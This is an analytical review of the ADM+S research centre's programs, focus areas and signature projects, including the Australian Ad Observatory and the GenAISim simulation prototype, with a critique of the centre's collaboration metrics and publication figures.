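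A focus year gives the Centre a reason to bring together people who work in one field. The 2025 symposium, at the University of Queensland, had 84 speakers, 27 per cent of them from industry, advocacy groups and media organisations. In total, 166 people attended in person and 25 watched online. Bill Shorten, a former minister for the NDIS, spoke about the scheme and the Robodebt Royal Commission. ABC Radio National later used a panel on governance after Robodebt for an episode of its *Law Report*.

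ADM+S reports that 98 per cent of survey respondents agreed the event had broadened their knowledge of the Centre's research on social services. This is a favourable result, but it does not show whether the event changed how anyone designs or runs a service.

Some achievements in a focus year would probably have happened anyway. The annual report's highlights for social services include a parliamentary committee's report on public sector AI, which cited a submission led by Kimberlee Weatherall of the University of Sydney. The committee set up its inquiry in September 2024 and published its report in February 2025, five months before the symposium. The committee used the Centre's work, but the focus year is very unlikely to be the reason.

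The research does not closely follow the calendar of focus years. ADM+S labels *The Use of Automated Knowledge in Organisations Project* with all four focus areas, as it does its projects on generative authenticity, inclusive AI and ecosystems. Researchers can continue these projects from one focus year to the next, while people from each field get a turn to question them about the results at the symposium.

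## How joint projects connect the programs and focus areas

In its first phase, the Centre spread its research across many small projects. ADM+S's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) lists 48. Some crossed program boundaries, but their teams could be very small. *Automated informality*, which falls under all four programs, has three researchers, and the insurance pricing project has seven. The signature projects that began in 2024 are much larger. Including students and affiliates, the Australian Ad Observatory, which studies online advertising, has 27 team members, and the inclusive AI project has 35.

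### From 48 projects to twelve

In ADM+S's July 2024 announcement of the projects, Centre director Julian Thomas described the change as a move from "discovery and investigation" to larger projects that combine the humanities and social sciences with computing and data science. In ADM+S's *2024 Annual Report released* (2025), he said the new projects responded to dramatic recent developments, notably popular generative AI. The Centre's founders had designed its program in 2018 and 2019, several years before ChatGPT.

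The Australian Research Council's midpoint review of the Centre probably did not prompt the change. The 2023 report lists both the signature projects and the completion of the review as tasks for 2024, so the Centre had chosen its new direction before the review was finished. ADM+S planned to keep implementing "agreed actions" from the review in 2026, with a strong focus on international impact and engagement, but its 2025 annual report does not list the review's recommendations.

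The Centre announced nine signature projects as new, while the 2025 report lists twelve. The other three are probably the digital inclusion projects: the Australian Digital Inclusion Index, Mapping the Digital Gap, and Measuring Digital Inclusion for First Nations Australians. If so, seven of the twelve are new, because two of the nine are second phases of the Ad Observatory and the Australian Search Experience.

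Shared staff connect the projects. Flora Salim, a computer scientist, and Jean Burgess, a media scholar, both work on the Ad Observatory, the project on cultural recommendation systems and the project on authenticity in generative AI. The Centre also requires cross-university selection panels or supervision for the positions and scholarships it funds. Doctoral students therefore have a link to a second university from the start, although both supervisors may come from the same discipline.

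### The Australian Ad Observatory, step by step

Unlike a billboard, which anyone can check, a targeted ad on a phone may reach only a few thousand people and then disappear, so regulators and consumer groups may never see it. Researchers call this a problem of observability, meaning how far outsiders can see and evaluate what a platform or automated system does.

The table matches the five main steps of the Ad Observatory's work to the programs' questions. The matching is illustrative, since the Centre does not formally divide the project this way.

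| Step | Program | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers donate the ads they see | Data | How can outsiders obtain a record of targeted advertising? |
| Software sorts the ads | Machines | How reliably can software recognise, say, a gambling ad? |
| Researchers analyse sequences of ads | Data and Machines | How does advertising to one person change over time? |
| Lawyers compare the ads with the rules | Institutions | Is the ad legal, and could a regulator act on it? |
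| Participants describe their experience | People | How do people understand and respond to the ads? |

In phase 1, volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded the ads they saw on Facebook. By March 2024, when the phase ended, the researchers had collected 328,107 unique ads from 1,909 participants, according to ADM+S.

A browser extension on a computer misses the ads people see in phone apps. For phase 2, the researchers used a mobile app that runs in the background and records images, text and video from the participant's screen. More than 400 people have taken part, and the collection now covers Instagram, TikTok and YouTube as well as Facebook.

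ADM+S researchers then sort the ads. For a case study on gambling, they distinguished sports betting, online casinos, lotteries and "social" games with gambling content. They also looked at the other ads the same people received. In phase 2 they developed software to identify particular categories automatically.

Even accurate software can produce many false matches when it looks for a rare kind of ad. Suppose 200 ads in a collection of 10,000 are for gambling. Software that finds 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest would flag 180 gambling ads and 196 others. More than half the flagged ads would not be for gambling, so a person would need to check them before anyone complained to a regulator.

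Phase 1 also led the researchers to study ads as sequences "tuned" to people's identities and daily routines. For example, two people might each see 20 alcohol ads in a month, but one sees them spread evenly while the other sees 15 on Friday evenings. A simple count would miss this difference, but the second pattern could matter much more to someone trying to drink less. In 2025 the team developed computational methods for finding such patterns.

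Legal analysis depends on how the ads were sorted. Australia's Interactive Gambling Act 2001 prohibits companies from offering online casino games to people in Australia, but allows licensed online betting on sport. If software labelled both as "gambling", a regulator could not use the labels to tell them apart. Environmental claims are harder to judge, because the text of an ad cannot show whether a product is as green as the advertiser says.

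Sequences of ads raise a further legal problem. Each of the 15 Friday ads might be lawful even if the pattern harms the person who receives them, and a rule that applies to ads one at a time would not address that harm. One aim of phase 2 is to examine whether current and proposed rules can deal with automated advertising, including ads made with generative AI.

Participants can add information that the recordings lack, such as whether an ad for baby products arrived after a miscarriage. The researchers also plan to compare three explanations of why a person received an ad: the platform's, the person's own and one based on the recorded ads. A platform might say it chose an ad because of someone's age and location, while the person believes their phone overheard a conversation. The recordings could show whether similar ads had appeared before that conversation, but not everything the advertising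 system used to choose the ad.

### What the Ad Observatory found and whom it missed

In phase 1, researchers found scams, misleading green marketing and ads for illegal gambling sites, according to ADM+S. In phase 2, before the 2025 federal election, they recorded political ads from third parties that often presented themselves as grassroots campaigns. Researchers also collected ads for alcohol, gambling, and sexual and reproductive health. These subjects extend well beyond news and media. The project's partners include VicHealth, a health promotion agency, and the consumer group CHOICE.

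Like the Search Experience, the Ad Observatory relies on volunteers, so its data is better evidence that these ads exist than of how common they are. Many phase 1 volunteers signed up after ABC News covered the project in April and May 2022, and the participants largely resembled the ABC's audience. People who never read ABC News may see quite different advertising. Ad collection also peaked around the 2022 federal election, so a simple count of the ads would give too much weight to one unusual month.

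Phase 2 is partly a response to this problem. ADM+S says it focuses on groups that advertisers target, including young people who see alcohol and gambling ads, older people who see scams, and people planning a family. Recruiting from these groups makes it easier to find the ads that concern them, but it does not produce a representative sample of Australians. Dividing the 400 participants by age, interest and platform also leaves researchers with small subgroups.

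Better recruitment also makes privacy harder to protect. A list of ads for fertility treatment or gambling can suggest something sensitive about the person who received them. An app that records a screen may also capture posts by friends who never agreed to take part, unless the software removes those posts. The researchers could reduce this risk by keeping only the ads, but they would lose some of the context that helps explain why an ad appeared or how it affected someone.

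### Shared tools: the Australian Internet Observatory

The mobile app came from work with the Australian Internet Observatory, a national research facility that the Centre initiated. The Centre announced the observatory in 2024, with funding from the Australian Research Data Commons, a government-supported body that provides data services to researchers. Five of the Centre's universities are partners in the observatory, along with Deakin University, which is not a Centre node.

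The facility has three main methods of data donation:

- **Browser extensions** record what a person sees on a website. They suit desktop use but miss phone apps.
- **Mobile capture** records what appears on a phone screen. It works across several apps but can collect sensitive material.
- **Data download packages** are files that platforms let users export about their own accounts. They can cover a long period, but only include what the platform puts in the file.

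Researchers can choose a method to suit their question. For example, one team uses data download packages to study TikTok users' experiences in a separate project called For You. The facility also provides tools for collecting social media posts through application programming interfaces (APIs), which platforms use to supply data to other software. Platforms can restrict or withdraw API access. Data donation gives researchers another route, although a redesigned app can still break their software.

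Besides data collection, the facility offers an online laboratory for analysis, systems for storing and governing data, and training. Its rules draw on the FAIR and CARE principles. FAIR calls for data that other researchers can find, access, combine and reuse. CARE gives Indigenous peoples authority over data about them and requires collective benefit. The two can conflict, since a community may reasonably refuse a reuse that would suit researchers.

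Shared tools are a practical way to connect research across fields. Media scholars can use the app to study gambling ads while computer scientists improve it. The Search Experience team planned to work with the facility in 2026 to extend its search simulation tool so that researchers outside the project could use it. Sharing a tool also spreads its errors. If the app regularly missed one type of video ad, every study that relied on it would undercount those ads.

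### GenAISim and the problem of testing a simulation

The Ad Observatory starts with records of what people saw, whereas GenAISim, another signature project, mostly concerns possible future events. Its researchers use large language models (LLMs) to build simulations for transport, urban policy and health. They aim to help decision-makers compare policies before adopting one, including when the people affected have conflicting goals.

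In 2025 the team built a prototype called SOCIA (Simulation Orchestration for Computational Intelligence with Agents), which turns a policy question in ordinary language into a working simulation. The agents are simulated people or organisations.

Suppose a city wants to know whether cheaper off-peak fares would reduce crowding on peak-hour buses. SOCIA would handle the question in three stages:

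1. It produces a blueprint of the simulated commuters, how they interact, the policy the city can change, and the real measurements that will test the result.
2. It writes the simulation code and adjusts it to fit real data, such as passenger counts.
3. It looks for differences between the simulated totals and the real ones, traces them to parts of the code, revises those parts and tests the simulation again.

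People can make small corrections during the process. At the Centre's 2025 symposium, researchers who tried the prototype asked to see more of its workings, including the prompts, revision history and code changes. Without these, a transport planner would have trouble finding an incorrect assumption.

Validation is harder because a simulation may match past data for the wrong reason, which the team calls "statistical mimicry". Imagine that 600 people take peak-hour buses and the off-peak fare has always been A$4. One simulation assumes that each dollar cut from the off-peak fare moves 50 people out of the peak. Another assumes that fixed working hours prevent anyone from moving. Both reproduce the 600 passengers. If the city cuts the off-peak fare to A$2, the first predicts 500 peak passengers and the second still predicts 600.

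To settle the question, the city would need evidence from a place where fares had changed, a trial of the new fare, or at least good information about commuters' working hours. More passenger counts at the old fare would not be enough. SOCIA checks individual behaviour as well as totals, which should help, but only if the team has reliable data on individuals.

The GenAISim team's own study of conversational agents gives another reason for caution. It tested whether beliefs, desires and intentions could guide an LLM's behaviour. These cues influenced the agents, but the models did not reliably keep them stable over time. A simulated commuter might therefore need to reach work by nine in one step and ignore that deadline in the next. The team also came third in one track of an international competition, the KDD Cup 2025, with an AI assistant that answers questions about images from wearable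 cameras. That result is evidence of technical skill, but the competition did not test predictions about public policy.

For 2026 the team planned a benchmark, GenAISim-Bench, to compare simulations with real outcomes and identify how they fail. It also planned a paper on where governments should and should not use the method. An agency needs both before it relies on SOCIA for a real decision.

Other signature projects face the same problem. The Search Experience team simulates search queries, and researchers on cultural recommendation systems simulate audiences to test news recommendations with the ABC. ADM+S reports that the search team is working with colleagues across the Centre on validation. Ad Observatory researchers also plan to simulate advertising, and could compare the results with real ads that people have donated. A good test developed for one project could expose errors in another,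 which connects the projects more closely than a shared topic does.

### What the project labels say about the grid

The Centre labels many projects by program and focus area. The table counts these labels for twelve projects from the Centre's online listings. The sample is small and covers both phases, so the proportions may differ across the full list.

| Labels on a project | Focus areas | Programs |
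|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 |
| One | 6 | 8 |
| Two | 0 | 1 |
| Three | 1 | 0 |
| All four | 5 | 1 |

In this sample, the program labels distinguish projects better than the focus area labels do. Eight of the twelve projects belong to just one program, while five belong to all four focus areas, including one on insurance pricing, which doesn't fit naturally under news and media. When a project is listed under all four areas, the labels are little help to someone looking for research on hospitals or welfare.

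ADM+S also applies its focus area labels inconsistently. It lists the Australian Digital Inclusion Index under all four focus areas, but Measuring Digital Inclusion for First Nations Australians under only news and media. The second project extends the first, and both measure people's access to the same kinds of technology.

The grid still has some use. *Testbed Australia*, a study of how companies use the country to try out new technology, is listed under People and mobilities, which fairly describes its work on drones and autonomous vehicles. When a broad project lists all four focus areas, it is probably general research rather than a study of each field. The Centre could make the labels more informative by naming a main focus area for each project and listing others only where the project has collected evidence.

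### Events, publications and collaboration

The Centre also measures whether its researchers form a cohesive team. The indicators improved between 2023 and 2025, but one fell well short of its target.

| Indicator | 2023 target | 2023 result | 2025 target | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-program events | 10 | 45 | 25 | 100 |
| Staff at the annual symposium | 150 | 129 | 150 | 157 |
| Supervisors working across institutions | 7 | 16 | 9 | 18 |
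| Cross-node publications | 70 | 53 | 110 | 63 |

A hundred cross-program events, nearly two a week, give researchers from different programs plenty of chances to meet, but the count does not measure what came of the meetings. Cross-node publications, which involve more than one of the Centre's universities, come closer to measuring joint work. There were 63 in 2025, down from 93 in 2024 and 47 short of the target.

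ADM+S responds that the share of papers that were cross-node rose from 18 per cent (93 of 518) to 50 per cent (63 of 125). It also says it shifted towards reports, datasets and other outputs outside academic publishing.

The 63 cross-node publications were 30 per cent of the Centre's publications in 2025, not 50 per cent. The Centre published 125 journal articles, 12 books, 23 book chapters and 51 conference papers, which add up to the total of 211 given elsewhere in the same report. The 50 per cent figure would be correct as a share of journal articles if all 63 cross-node publications were articles.

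The 2024 total of 518 is also a doubtful base, because it is more than twice the Centre's publication count for 2023 (193) or 2025 (211). It may include conference presentations or other work that the later total leaves out, or 2024 may have been an exceptional year.

Whether the share rose or fell between 2024 and 2025 depends on how many of the 518 items from 2024 were comparable publications. If all of them were, the share rose from 18 to 30 per cent. If the comparable total for 2024 was close to those for 2023 and 2025, the share fell from between 44 and 48 per cent to 30 per cent. With about 311 comparable publications in 2024, the share would not have changed. The Centre could settle this by publishing the 2024 total by type.

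The shift to other outputs is also a weak explanation for the missed target, because the Centre still met its 2025 targets for journal articles, books, book chapters and conference papers. Timing is a better explanation, since most signature projects began in 2024 and joint papers can take years to appear. ADM+S (2026) describes the projects as "now well established", so the figures for 2026 and 2027 should be a fairer test.

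Even a high cross-node figure would be weak evidence that the programs are connected. It counts papers written across universities, so it includes a paper by two computer scientists at different universities but misses one by a lawyer and a computer scientist at the same university. Counting papers by authors from different disciplines would be an improvement, though such a paper may still consist of two separate halves. A better test is whether one discipline's work changes another's, as it would if the Ad Observatory's lawyers persuaded its programmers to separate online casinos from licensed betting.
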